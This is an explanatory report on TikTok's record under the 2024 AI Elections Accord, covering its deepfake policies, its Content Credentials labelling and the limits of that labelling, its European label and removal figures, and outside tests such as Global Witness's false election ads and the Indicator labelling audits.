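# How TikTok kept its 2024 AI Elections Accord commitments

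## What did TikTok promise in the 2024 AI Elections Accord?

The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections is a voluntary agreement among technology companies about election deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made video, audio and images that show people saying or doing things they never said or did. TikTok and 19 other companies signed it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference. They promised that for the rest of 2024 they would try to detect deceptive AI content about elections, respond to it and teach the public about it.

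More than four billion people in over 40 countries were due to vote in 2024, and the first election deepfakes had already appeared. *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (Bond, 2024) described two of them. An apparent AI imitation of President Biden had discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's January primary, and a fake recording had purported to capture a leading Slovak candidate claiming to rig the September 2023 vote. In *Meeting the moment* (2024), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that by the end of 2023 everyone seemed to agree that something had to happen, but too few people were doing enough, especially together.

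### Who signed

The first 20 signatories included companies that make AI tools, such as OpenAI, Adobe and the voice-cloning startup ElevenLabs, and companies that run platforms, such as Meta, Snap and X. The image generator Midjourney was notably absent at the launch. Seven more companies and organizations joined later (Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and ZEFR). The Munich Security Conference, which coordinates the group, now lists 27 signatories.

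The launch press release, AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), lists the company as "TikTok". Neither the release nor the accord itself, Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), names TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The accord covers content that people create or distribute through the signatories' own platforms and models, and no clause extends it to parent or sister companies. LinkedIn signed separately even though its owner, Microsoft, had also signed.

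So on a plain reading, the accord doesn't cover ByteDance's other products, such as the video editor CapCut. A deepfake made with one of them would come under the accord only once someone posted it to TikTok.

### What counts as deceptive AI election content

The accord covers convincing AI-made recordings and pictures that "deceptively fake or alter" how candidates, election officials or other key figures in an election look or sound, or what they do. It also covers such content when it gives voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote.

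The accord doesn't cover AI-written text, so a chatbot could write a thousand comments with the wrong polling date and none of them would count. It also doesn't cover conventional edits made without AI ("cheapfakes"), such as slowing down a real clip so that a candidate sounds drunk. The signatories acknowledged in the accord that cheapfakes can serve the same purposes, but none of the eight commitments deals with them. An AI video of a brawl at a polling station that never happened might also fall outside the accord, if nobody in it is a candidate or an official and it contains no false voting instructions.

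The accord also excludes models meant for research or mainly for business customers. Its commitments on detection and response only cover content "intended for public distribution", which seems to leave out private messages.

### The eight commitments

According to the press release, the commitments apply where they are relevant to a company's services. For a chip designer like Arm, that excuses most of the list. TikTok has much less room, because it hosts other people's videos and also offers AI effects, which let users alter their own footage with AI. Here is what each commitment asks of a company in that position:

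1. Develop technology to reduce the risk. As a host, TikTok could build classifiers, which are programs that estimate whether a clip is AI-made. For its AI effects, the promise is to work "toward" attaching machine-readable information to realistic output. One example is Content Credentials, signed metadata that records how someone made a file, which follows a standard from the industry body C2PA.
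2. Assess AI models for election risks. TikTok would need to find out whether people could use its AI effects to fake a candidate. It would not have to publish the answer.
3. Seek to detect deceptive AI election content that viewers could mistake for real. The text gives a menu of methods, joined by "and/or": detection technology, reading the identifiers that AI companies attach to their output, content moderation, letting creators disclose their use of AI, and letting the public report suspicious videos.
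4. Seek to "appropriately address" the content that TikTok detects. The examples are publishing a policy and working to add context, so that viewers know a clip is AI-made. Removal isn't among the examples, and platforms should take care to protect satire, art, education and political expression.
5. Share good practice with other companies, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals. If Meta had already found a fake, for instance, a shared fingerprint of the file could help TikTok find copies.
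6. Tell the public how the company deals with this content. Publishing the relevant policies would do, and the text doesn't call for any figures.
7. Keep talking to civil society groups, academics and other experts.
8. Support public awareness, through education campaigns, tools that give users context, open-source software or help for organisations that work on the problem. For TikTok this mostly means media literacy videos and voting information inside the app.

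The commitments use weak verbs. A company that promises "seeking to detect" deepfakes can keep its word while missing nearly all of them. As Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, said in Governing's *Big Tech's New Rules of the Road for AI and Elections* (2024), "Seeking is one thing, doing is another." The detection methods come after the words "this might include" and the responses after "may include", so none of them is compulsory. TikTok had arguably met the literal terms of commitment 3 on the day it signed, because it already let creators declare AI content and had announced a way to report election misinformation in 2020.

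A platform would presumably breach the accord if it made no attempt at detection, published no policy and ran no awareness campaign. TikTok was far from that position in February 2024.

### No numbers, no reports, no audit

The commitments applied "through 2024" and set no target for how many deepfakes a platform should catch, or how fast. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a think tank at New York University's law school, found that the accord had no compulsory reporting, no agreed metrics, and no opportunity for independent groups to audit what companies said about themselves. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) compared the transparency pledge with the Santa Clara Principles, an existing standard for social media companies. Those principles list specific disclosures, including enforcement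 numbers and the accuracy rates of automated decisions, while the accord lists none.

TikTok also faced firmer obligations in the EU. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks, including risks to elections. In April 2024, the European Commission gave these platforms specific guidance on elections in its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). TikTok is also a signatory of the EU disinformation code, according to the Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). Signatories publish regular reports with data. The code, voluntary since it began in 2018, became part of the Digital Services Act's framework on 1 July 2025.

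### What TikTok already had

To work out what the accord could have changed, it helps to know what TikTok was doing before it signed:

- 3 October 2019: Chandlee (2019), in *Understanding our policies around paid ads*, announced that TikTok would not accept paid ads for or against a candidate, party or political issue.
- 5 August 2020: Pappas (2020), in *Combating misinformation and election interference on TikTok*, announced an explicit ban on "synthetic or manipulated content" that distorts the truth of events in a potentially harmful way.
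- 21 April 2023: a duty to label realistic AI content took effect, as part of the new rules that de Bailliencourt (2023), in *Helping creators understand our rules with refreshed Community Guidelines*, had announced in March.
- 21 April 2023: under the same rules, the Associated Press reported, users could no longer post deepfakes of public figures making political or commercial endorsements.
- 19 September 2023: in TikTok's *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content* (2023), the company introduced the creator label, an "AI-generated" notice that uploaders switch on themselves, and said it would start testing an automatic one.
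- January 2024: TikTok opened its US election centre, an in-app page of voting information made with the nonprofit Democracy Works, which Loftus (2024), in *Protecting election integrity in 2024*, had promised on 18 January.

The 2020 ban is wider than the accord in one way. Pappas wrote that it was meant for "shallow or deep fakes", so it also covers the cheapfakes that the accord's definition leaves out. Loftus also mentioned consultations with more than 50 experts, which roughly matches commitment 7. *Our work to prepare for the Irish Referendum and the European elections* (Morgan, 2024), published two days before the signing, described an information page already live in the app for Ireland's March referendum and plans for the European elections in June.

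Theo Bertram, TikTok's vice president for public policy in Europe, said in the press release that the accord "builds on our continued investment" in election integrity. Bond judged that the agreement as a whole mostly described work already under way.

If the accord made a difference at TikTok, it should show in work the company wasn't already doing. TikTok was still testing its automatic label in September 2023, so an obvious next step was to recognise AI content from other companies' tools. Another was to mark the output of its own AI effects in a form that other platforms could read. Nothing on the list above involves testing those effects for election misuse, sharing technical signals with rivals, or committing to publish figures on election deepfakes.

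### The early reactions

Critics immediately attacked the accord's lack of enforcement. The Brennan Center (2024) called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" and asked how anyone could tell whether the accord was more than "PR window-dressing". It wanted monthly reports from every signatory, with details such as how much AI content the company had removed and under which policies, how many moderators it employed, and how many of them were fluent in the languages of the countries holding elections. It also objected that the accord left out AI-written text and that signatories like Meta and Stability AI give away AI models that anyone can misuse.

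In Public Citizen's *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI* (2024), the advocacy group's executive vice president, Lisa Gilbert, welcomed the pledge but said that self-policing was "not enough". She wanted the companies to support new laws on political deepfakes and to hold back risky technology, especially text-to-video tools, until adequate safeguards existed. *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), from the media advocacy group Free Press, was harsher. The group's counsel, Nora Benavidez, said that tech companies make vague promises every election cycle and then fail to deliver fully. She argued that technology alone would not solve the problem, and wanted the companies to employ enough people to review moderation decisions and to audit and train the automated tools.

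The first argument for a voluntary pact was speed, since elections were weeks away in some places and the US Congress had passed no law on AI in politics. Smith's main argument was that the accord got the companies whose tools can make deepfakes and the companies whose platforms spread them to sign the same document. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, that each company rightly had its own content policies and that nobody was trying to impose a "straitjacket". O'Brien and Swenson thought the accord's vagueness had probably helped to attract such a mixed group, which included X, whose owner Elon Musk had sharply cut its moderation teams.

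Smith's argument about the two halves of the industry is sound and applies directly to TikTok. TikTok can only read a label in a file's metadata if the company that made the AI tool put one there, and no platform can arrange that alone. Even the Brennan Center accepted that the accord could make a real difference if companies followed through robustly. But neither point is a reason the signatories couldn't also have promised to publish some numbers. A reporting duty would still have let companies set their own content policies, and without one the public had to rely on whatever each company chose to disclose.

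### Three tests for TikTok's record

Because the accord requires so little, a simple "kept" or "broken" verdict on TikTok would say almost nothing. A more useful approach is to put three questions to each thing the company did:

- Did TikTok take the step at all?
- Did the step match what TikTok had announced?
- Did the step work?

Whether TikTok acted, whether it did what it announced, and whether its measures worked are separate questions that can easily have different answers. For example, TikTok could launch an automatic label, apply it to fewer kinds of file than it had announced, and still miss most of the AI videos that people upload. The accord's wording helps answer little beyond the first question. TikTok's own announcements are a better standard for the second, since they tend to be more specific than anything the companies signed in Munich. The third usually needs evidence from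 outsiders, because a platform can count only the fakes it caught.

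## How well did TikTok's automatic labels work on AI content made elsewhere?

TikTok started reading other companies' AI markers on 9 May 2024, three months after it signed the accord. Until then, it had automatically labeled only videos made with its own AI effects. TikTok said in *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024) that it was the first video-sharing platform to use Content Credentials, the signed metadata that the accord mentions.

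After Munich, TikTok took a new step of the kind the accord describes, but there is much less evidence that it worked. When journalists tested the automatic label in October 2025, TikTok didn't apply it to any of their AI videos from other companies' tools.

### How Content Credentials work, and how they fail

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded polling station, saves it and posts it on TikTok. If everything goes to plan, this is what happens:

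1. OpenAI's software writes a record into the image file. The record names the tool and includes a standard code for AI-made media, from a vocabulary maintained by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.
2. The software also computes a hash of the picture, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture. It puts the hash in the record and signs the record cryptographically.
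3. The user uploads the file to TikTok with the record still inside.
4. TikTok's software finds the record, checks it and reads the code for AI-made media.
5. TikTok adds an "AI-generated" label to the post. According to TikTok's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for late 2024, the uploader can't remove it.

The hash and signature make the record "tamper-evident" (Goldman, 2024, *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe’s Content Credentials*). If someone edits the picture or rewrites the record to hide the AI code, the picture and the record no longer match.

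If the same person uploads a screenshot of the picture instead, TikTok doesn't label it. The phone saves the screenshot as a new file without OpenAI's record, so TikTok's software finds no record to base a label on. The signature doesn't help, because it can only reveal that a record was altered, not that one is missing.

TikTok also can't treat a missing Content Credentials record as suspicious. In May 2024, almost every genuine photo lacked one because Leica had only recently launched the first camera with Content Credentials built in.

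Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, told Goldman that the standard combines metadata with watermarks and digital fingerprints, which could in principle help identify a picture after the metadata is gone. But Goldman also noted research showing that the watermarks were easy to remove. In its announcement, TikTok described only reading metadata, and warned that a file "needs to have the Content Credentials metadata" to get a label.

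Rao also said the system was meant to help people who want to prove that their content is authentic, rather than to identify all AI content. Someone faking a candidate's confession wants to hide its origin, and can easily do so by taking a screenshot.

### Which AI tools attached credentials in 2024

Even an honest uploader depended on the AI tool to write the record. The signatories described their own practices in AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, which covers February to September 2024. Together with Goldman's reporting and the company responses that the Brennan Center (2025) collected, it gives a decent picture of who was doing what:

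| Company | How it marked its AI output |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content Credentials on DALL·E 3 images; promised for Sora video |
| Microsoft | Content Credentials on images from Bing Image Creator, Designer and Copilot |
| Adobe | Content Credentials on Firefly images |
| Respeecher | Content Credentials on cloned audio |
| Stability AI | Content Credentials on output from its online interface for developers |
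| Google | Its own SynthID watermark; still "exploring" Content Credentials |
| Meta | A visible label and an invisible watermark on photorealistic images |
| Amazon | An invisible watermark on Titan images; Content Credentials in development |
| ElevenLabs | A public tool for checking whether a clip came from its software |

TikTok's new reader couldn't identify AI content covered by the last four rows unless the uploader or another tool had added a record. Stability AI is a mixed case because it also gives away models that people can run on their own computers. The Brennan Center noted that the company hadn't mentioned any way to identify those models' output.

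The other problem is that the big AI tools that attached credentials mostly made still images, while TikTok is mostly a video platform. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was still a limited research preview in September 2024. TikTok could read credentials on photo posts, but an image loses its original file structure when somebody edits it into a video. TikTok then has no credentials to read unless the editing software writes a new record.

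TikTok had warned in May 2024 that the increase in automatic labels "may be gradual at first" and would depend on other companies adopting the standard. The Content Authenticity Initiative, Adobe's partner project for promoting the standard, also said in *A step closer to social media consumers* that broad availability would take time.

### What became of the May 2024 promises

TikTok's announcement contained three separate promises about Content Credentials, and they didn't all turn out the same way.

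TikTok said it had started that day to roll out a feature that reads credentials on images and videos. According to ABC News' *TikTok to automatically label AI-generated content*, the feature was due to reach all users worldwide within weeks. By its own account, TikTok kept this promise: it reported the feature as live in its September update and again in its EU report for the second half of 2024.

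In May 2024, TikTok said that reading credentials on audio was "coming soon". Two weeks later, in a letter to US Senator Mark Warner, TikTok (2024) mentioned only images and videos, and the same was true in September. Its EU reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 describe the feature but don't mention an audio launch. TikTok probably didn't deliver this during the accord's term, and it doesn't seem to have explained why.

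The lack of audio coverage was an awkward gap for an election measure, because two deepfakes that had alarmed people before the accord was signed in Munich, the fake Biden call and the Slovak recording, were both audio. Respeecher was already attaching credentials to its audio files, so TikTok would have had some to read.

TikTok promised to start attaching credentials to its own AI content "over the coming months", and to keep them in the file when people download it. Other platforms could then recognise the content, and anyone could check it with C2PA's free Verify tool. In September TikTok said it had "started attaching" credentials, but didn't say which effects this covered or how many files. A year later, Greer (2025) wrote in *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* that the company had extended credentials to new features in the first half of 2025, so the original coverage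 was evidently incomplete.

The Brennan Center rated TikTok's commitment on provenance technology as "met", based on TikTok's letter to Warner, the September update and an email from the company. Those are reasonable sources for whether TikTok launched a feature, but they can't show how often it worked.

TikTok said in its email that its investment in detection and labelling "has paid off". As evidence, it gave a figure for how many rule-breaking videos it had removed before anyone reported them, but that removal rate doesn't measure how many AI videos were labelled.

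### What the label counts can and can't show

TikTok does publish label counts for Europe, as part of its reporting under the EU disinformation code. The totals below cover the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway:

| Period | Creator labels | Automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 6,425,717 | 3,017,800 |
| January–June 2025 | about 8.7 million | about 5.5 million |
| July–December 2025 | 10,242,651 | 22,493,536 |

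The middle row comes from Greer, who reported increases of 36% for creator labels and 81% for automatic ones. Those increases imply late 2024 figures of about 6.4 million and 3.0 million, which match the full report for that period. For the EU alone, the late 2024 figures were slightly lower, at 6,362,451 and 2,970,847. The last row comes from TikTok's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025, when automatic labels roughly quadrupled in six months.

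These numbers don't show how well TikTok labelled content made elsewhere, because the automatic count combines uploads that carry Content Credentials with videos made using TikTok's own AI effects. TikTok knows when someone has used its own effects, so those videos are easy to label. If a new effect becomes popular, the count rises even if TikTok recognises no more files from OpenAI or Adobe than before.

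The country figures also look odd. In late 2024, TikTok added 74,704 automatic labels in Hungary and only 7,936 in Greece, which has a similar population, even though Greek users added more than three times as many creator labels as Hungarian users did. Hungarians are unlikely to have posted nine times as much AI content as Greeks. The count probably depends heavily on which tools people use, or on which features TikTok offers in each country, but TikTok published the figures without an explanation.

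The bigger problem is that there's no total for AI videos uploaded to TikTok, so we can't calculate what share it labeled automatically. Three million automatic labels would cover 75% of uploads if people had uploaded four million AI videos, but only 3% if they had uploaded a hundred million. Growth in the number of labels doesn't show that coverage improved either. If automatic labels rise by 81% while AI uploads triple, TikTok is missing a larger share than before.

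TikTok would struggle to count the AI videos it fails to recognise, but it could publish an estimate based on a random sample of uploads that people have carefully checked. Without such an estimate, someone has to upload videos they already know are AI-made and check whether TikTok labels them.

The number of creators who have used TikTok's labeling tool is even less informative. TikTok said in May 2024 that more than 37 million had done so since the previous autumn, and it repeated that figure in its September update.

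### What outside tests found

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published the first big test of this kind in October 2025. Its journalists spent three weeks posting AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the 516 posts, or about 33%. Pinterest, the best performer on AI images, labelled only 55%.

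TikTok labelled the content that the journalists had made with TikTok's own in-app tool. It labelled none of their AI videos from other companies, although it had announced in May 2024 that it would recognise such videos.

One possible explanation is that TikTok read the records but didn't use them to show labels. Andy Parsons, who runs Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes keep it for internal use. He was speaking about platforms in general, so this may not apply to TikTok. If it does, the practice would still fall short of the announcement, which promised labels that users could see.

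TikTok declined to comment on the record, though it gave Indicator background information. Like Meta and Pinterest, it didn't dispute the findings. The companies held that AI labelling is a work in progress and will improve.

TikTok's labelling had improved by Indicator's second audit, in March 2026. Indicator created more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them on the same five platforms. TikTok labelled about a third. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest rate, at 67%, while YouTube labelled roughly half and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether a file was labelled depended on the AI tool, the device used for the upload and the platform.

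Some of TikTok's misses weren't entirely its fault. Meta didn't seem to be attaching Content Credentials. IPTC explained that Meta AI instead puts its AI marker in an older type of photo metadata, which TikTok, LinkedIn and YouTube apparently don't check. Google and OpenAI both use Content Credentials but follow different versions of the standard, and some platforms can handle only one version.

That doesn't excuse TikTok's result, though. LinkedIn also missed the Meta content, but it reached 67% by recognising everything from Google and OpenAI. So about two thirds of the test files had credentials that a platform could read, and TikTok labelled only about half that number. IPTC also reported that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had labelled all of the OpenAI content. It did not list TikTok, even though TikTok had set out in 2024 to read credentials from companies including OpenAI.

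One weakness of test uploads is that journalists may not post the way ordinary users do. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Delft in the Netherlands, examined real posts instead. Kuipers used AI-related hashtags to collect more than 12,000 videos from TikTok and YouTube Shorts, then checked a sample by hand against each platform's labelling rules.

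On TikTok, most of the labels she found came from creators, and very few seemed to come from the platform. Many videos that needed a label under TikTok's rules didn't have one. YouTube labelled more videos, but often ones that didn't meet its own criteria for a label.

These videos should have been fairly easy cases, because people who add a hashtag like #aiart aren't trying very hard to hide their use of AI. For the same reason, the study offers little evidence about deliberate deception. Kuipers found hardly any automatic labels, whereas TikTok reported almost two for every three creator labels in Europe in the first half of 2025. One possible explanation is that most automatic labels go on videos made with TikTok's own effects, whose users may not add AI hashtags. This is only a guess, since her sample was neither random nor limited to Europe.

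The most relevant study for misinformation is Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). The fact-checking organisation and its partners collected posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, with widely viewed posts more likely to be chosen, and professional fact-checkers assessed them. About a quarter of the TikTok posts contained false or misleading claims, and 24% of those misleading posts included AI-made images or video.

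Across all the platforms, only 16.5% of the misleading AI posts had a visible label, whether from the creator or the platform. Labelled posts on TikTok almost certainly made up 14% of all the misleading AI posts, compared with 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and zero elsewhere. Science Feedback gives these figures as each platform's own labelling rate, but the overall rate can't be higher than every platform's rate, and the figures add up to almost exactly 16.5%.

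On that reading, TikTok did somewhat better. If the samples were the same size, TikTok had about 60% of all the misleading AI posts, but only about 23% of the ones on TikTok had a label. TikTok puts its label on the video itself, where people can see it, while YouTube usually puts its label in the description. Most of the misleading AI posts on TikTok were about health, so these figures don't measure how well it labeled election deepfakes.

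None of these tests can measure how TikTok performed in 2024, when the accord applied. Both the platforms and the AI tools kept changing. For instance, Google was attaching credentials more consistently by March 2026 than five months earlier. The label probably did not work much better in 2024, when fewer tools attached credentials and hardly any of those made video. But TikTok could have broken something since then, and no one seems to have run a comparable test in 2024.

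When TikTok launched the feature, Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights group WITNESS, told ABC News that "parts of the picture are falling into place". After the first audit, he told Indicator that tech executives weren't taking the loss of trust in visual evidence seriously.

### Invisible watermarks and a seat at C2PA

In November 2025, a month after the first audit, TikTok (2025) acknowledged that labels can disappear when people edit content or upload it again elsewhere. In response, it planned to add an invisible watermark, which only TikTok can read, to content made with its own AI tools. According to the Daily Mirror's *TikTok announces updates designed to increase transparency around AIGC*, TikTok would also add the watermark to uploads that already have Content Credentials.

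TikTok's own watermark fixes part of the screenshot problem. If someone uploads the polling station picture with OpenAI's record intact, TikTok can now add its watermark. When another user reposts a copy, TikTok may still recognise it if the watermark survives. But if the first user uploads a screenshot, there's no record to trigger the watermark, so TikTok can't use either one to recognise the picture. Other platforms can't read the watermark, so it doesn't help them.

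TikTok said in November 2025 that it had helped label over 1.3 billion videos worldwide. By July 2026 the total had risen to over 3 billion pieces of content, according to C2PA (2026). That figure combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and the labels that creators add themselves. Again, there's no estimate of how much AI content went unlabelled.

C2PA published the figure on 27 July 2026, when it announced that TikTok had moved up from ordinary membership to its steering committee. TikTok now has a say in the technical standard, so it could push to fix problems like the mismatch between Google's and OpenAI's versions. But companies can join the committee without first fixing their own use of the standard. Meta joined in September 2024, and a year and a half later Indicator found that it still didn't seem to be attaching credentials to images and videos from its own AI.

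## Did TikTok keep election deepfakes and false voting claims off its platform?

Labeling a clip as AI-made doesn't stop it from spreading. TikTok's rules called for removing the most harmful fakes. TikTok took down more than 50,000 AI-made or edited videos in Europe in the second half of 2024, but its figures don't show how many it missed.

Outside checks gave mixed results. TikTok blocked every false election ad in a British test and approved every one in an Irish test. In Germany, three unlabelled deepfakes of a leading politician were still on TikTok in late October 2024, after researchers had reported them.

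### What the rules banned

TikTok's policy on edited media and AI-generated content took effect in May 2024, three months after the Munich signing. The duty to disclose realistic AI content stayed in place, and creators could meet it with a sticker or a caption like "synthetic" instead of the creator label. TikTok also banned some content outright, so a label didn't make it acceptable. For elections, the important bans were on misleading content that falsely showed:

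- an authoritative source, such as a fake bulletin from a real news organisation
- a crisis event, such as a war or a natural disaster
- a public figure taking a position on an election or a political issue
- a public figure being degraded or harassed
- a public figure being politically endorsed or condemned by someone else

The last two rules came in after the accord. TikTok had banned faked endorsements by public figures since 2023, but the newer rules also protect politicians from faked statements about them by other people. For example, an AI-generated video of a crowd of nurses denouncing the health minister breaks the rules, even though the minister says nothing in it.

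On paper, this goes further than the accord, which does not call for removal. TikTok's separate rules on civic and election integrity covered false claims about how to vote, whether or not they were made with AI.

### How TikTok handled a suspect video

Suppose someone posts an AI clip of a candidate announcing that she has withdrawn from the race. According to TikTok, its process in Europe worked roughly like this:

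1. Automated systems scan the clip. If they are highly confident that it breaks a rule, they can remove it without waiting for a person.
2. Otherwise, a specialist misinformation moderator looks at it. The moderator can consult a database of claims that fact-checkers have already examined.
3. If the claim is new and hard to verify, TikTok can ask one of its 14 European fact-checking partners. They assess whether the claim is true, but TikTok decides what to do about it.
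4. TikTok removes the clip if it breaks the rules. If nobody can establish the truth in time, TikTok adds an "unverified" label and keeps the clip out of the For You feed, its main stream of recommended videos. The clip stays online.

Users can report videos too, and fact-checkers can send in leads of their own. During EU elections, fact-checkers and civil society groups could also alert platforms through a Rapid Response System. TikTok received two of these alerts before France's snap election and 11 about Romania's presidential election.

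Outside fact-checkers seem to have played a small part. They reviewed 161 videos in the weeks before the French vote. For the Romanian election, TikTok counted about six fact-checking tasks that matched its election keywords, while it removed more than 5,500 election-related posts between late October and 17 December. Some fact-checks may not have matched the keywords, but TikTok's own staff and software must have made nearly all of the decisions to remove posts.

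### What the removal figures show

TikTok publishes removal figures for its policy on AI and edited media in Europe:

| Place and period | Videos removed |
|---|---|
| EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, July–December 2024 | 51,618 |
| Same countries, January–June 2025 | under 25,000 |
| France, weeks before and during the 2024 snap election | 469 |
| Romania, four weeks up to the 2024 presidential vote | 34 |

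*TikTok's Fifth Transparency Report* (Greer, 2025) describes the first figure as "synthetic media videos". It isn't a count of election deepfakes, because it includes conventional edits and covers every subject. For example, it would include a fake celebrity endorsement of a diet pill.

Users in these countries had watched the removed videos about 405 million times, including 312 million views in France. The overall average was about 7,800 views per video, but this is only a rough figure because TikTok counts videos by where people posted them and views by where people watched them. Still, TikTok clearly didn't catch all of these videos early.

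The election figures are hard to interpret. TikTok removed 937 videos in Romania under this policy during the second half of 2024, or about 140 every four weeks, but it reported only 34 for the four weeks before the presidential vote. It didn't explain whether the lower figure counted only videos about the election or whether TikTok had removed far fewer fakes than usual at the most sensitive time.

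In the first half of 2025, removals across the whole region fell by 53%. This may be good news, as Greer's heading, "clearer labels, fewer takedowns", suggests. People may have posted fewer banned fakes, or more of them may have disclosed their use of AI and so stayed within the rules. But removals would also fall if TikTok's systems became worse at spotting fakes, or if the fakes became harder to spot, so we can't tell what happened from the number of removals alone.

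Views of removed videos fell by 47%, less than the number of removed videos did, so the average removed video had about 13% more views than in the previous half-year. You wouldn't expect that increase if TikTok were catching fakes sooner.

### Why 97% doesn't mean what it seems to

TikTok told the Brennan Center that in the third quarter of 2024 it took down 97% of the videos in question before any user reported them. In its EU report, TikTok gave a similar rate for the whole half-year, more than 98% worldwide, for videos that broke its misinformation rules.

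Neither figure is specific to AI. TikTok's misinformation rules also cover conspiracy theories and false medical claims, which people can spread without AI by talking to a camera, so TikTok could score well on both figures while missing most deepfakes.

More importantly, the proactive rate leaves out everything TikTok never found. If people uploaded 1,000 election deepfakes, TikTok might find and remove 97 itself, remove three more after users reported them, and never act on the other 900. Its proactive rate would be 97%, even though it had removed only a tenth of the deepfakes. Ignoring the three user reports would have raised the rate to 100%.

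TikTok's figures for the June 2024 European elections have the same weakness, because they cover only posts that TikTok caught. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reported that TikTok had removed 43,000 posts for misinformation and over 2,600 under its election rules in the four weeks up to and during the vote. TikTok said it had removed over 96% of the misinformation posts before anyone reported them, and over 80% before anyone saw them. The second rate is more useful because it at least measures speed.

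### What happened when Global Witness submitted false ads

Outsiders can get around this problem by submitting false claims to TikTok themselves and seeing which ones it approves. The campaign group Global Witness did this with ads at least three times in 2024. Platforms review ads before publishing them, so the group could withdraw the approved ones before anyone saw them.

These tests should have been easy for TikTok. Its ad policy prohibited any reference to an election, so its reviewers only had to notice that an ad was about voting, without working out whether its claims were true.

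Global Witness ran the first test just before the European elections in June, submitting 16 ads aimed at Irish voters and giving the platforms at least 48 hours to review them. One ad told people to vote by text message, claiming that election workers were altering ballots, according to Digital Watch's *TikTok fails disinformation test ahead of EU elections, study reveals* (2024). RTÉ's *TikTok approved election disinformation ads targeting Ireland* reports that others gave false information about the voting age or incited force against immigrant voters.

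TikTok approved all 16 ads that a group submitted in a disinformation test before the EU vote, eNCA's *TikTok fails 'disinformation test' before EU vote, study shows* reported. YouTube caught 14 of the same ads, while X blocked them all and suspended the group's accounts. TikTok later said it had introduced new practices for moderating political ads.

The next test, before the UK general election in July, went much better. Global Witness (2024) submitted four ads from Brazil, Denmark, Kenya and the UK. One claimed to come from a made-up "UK Election Authority" and threatened people who tried to vote without a special logo on their driving licence. TikTok and YouTube stopped all four.

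TikTok failed completely in Ireland and passed in Britain a few weeks later. Global Witness suspected that platforms enforce their rules more strictly in Europe and the US than in Africa, Asia and South America. That may be true in general, but it can't explain different results in two European countries. The new practices might explain them, but four ads is a very small test.

Any changes TikTok made did not stop it from approving false election ads in the US. In September, Global Witness submitted the same eight ads to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. Oremus (2024) reported that the ads' false claims included that voters had to pass an English test and that Donald Trump's convictions made him ineligible. TikTok approved four of the eight. Facebook also approved false election ads, although Global Witness found that the companies, especially Facebook, had improved since a similar investigation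 two years earlier.

TikTok rejected the ads that named a candidate, which suggests that its screening detected politicians' names more reliably than other election content. If so, it was prone to missing ads with false claims about voting requirements, which could keep someone from voting and don't need to mention a politician.

TikTok's spokesman, Ben Rathe, told Fortune (2024) that TikTok had wrongly approved the four ads "during the first stage of moderation", but that they "did not run on our platform". This is true, but it is a weak defence because Global Witness deleted the ads before they could run. A later stage of moderation might have stopped them, but the test ended before TikTok could show that.

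The September test used text ads (Newsday, 2024), so it measured how well TikTok enforced its election rules on advertisers, not how well it detected deepfakes. A platform could catch all eight ads by searching for the word "vote" and still be unable to recognise a cloned voice.

### The deepfakes that stayed up in Germany

*Angstmache & Feindbilder* ("Fearmongering and Enemy Images") (Wegner, 2024), a German monitoring study, provides some direct evidence on deepfakes. It was a project of the German-Austrian Digital Media Observatory, which brings together university researchers and the fact-checking teams of four news organisations. They searched Facebook, Instagram and TikTok around the European elections, from 3 to 14 June 2024, and collected 101 suspicious posts.

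Deepfakes were rare. Most of the false claims were about migration or election fraud, and people often spread them with ordinary text and images. Facebook and Instagram displayed fact-checks on 22 of the posts. The team found none on TikTok, which used fact-checkers mainly to advise its moderators. TikTok can still remove false videos under that system, but viewers of any it leaves up may never learn that a fact-checker has debunked the claim.

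The team then reported 15 posts, eight of them on TikTok, through the platforms' normal reporting tools. Neither company responded to any report, and 12 of the posts were still online on 24 September.

Three of the eight TikTok posts were videos of Green candidates asking for votes, which the team considered undeclared political advertising. But TikTok allows unpaid campaign videos, and the study offers no evidence that anyone paid to promote these, so they probably didn't break the rules. The other five posts made false or misleading claims. At least one of them, a video about a fake supermarket leaflet, disappeared, but only about three weeks after the report.

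The more serious case was a nine-second deepfake of Ricarda Lang, then co-leader of the Greens, which the team found when it repeated the exercise around the 1 September elections in Saxony and Thuringia. It shows her lip trembling as if she is trying not to cry. Three versions were circulating on TikTok, the oldest from 21 August, and none had an AI label. The team reported all three and got no answer, and they were still online on 27 October.

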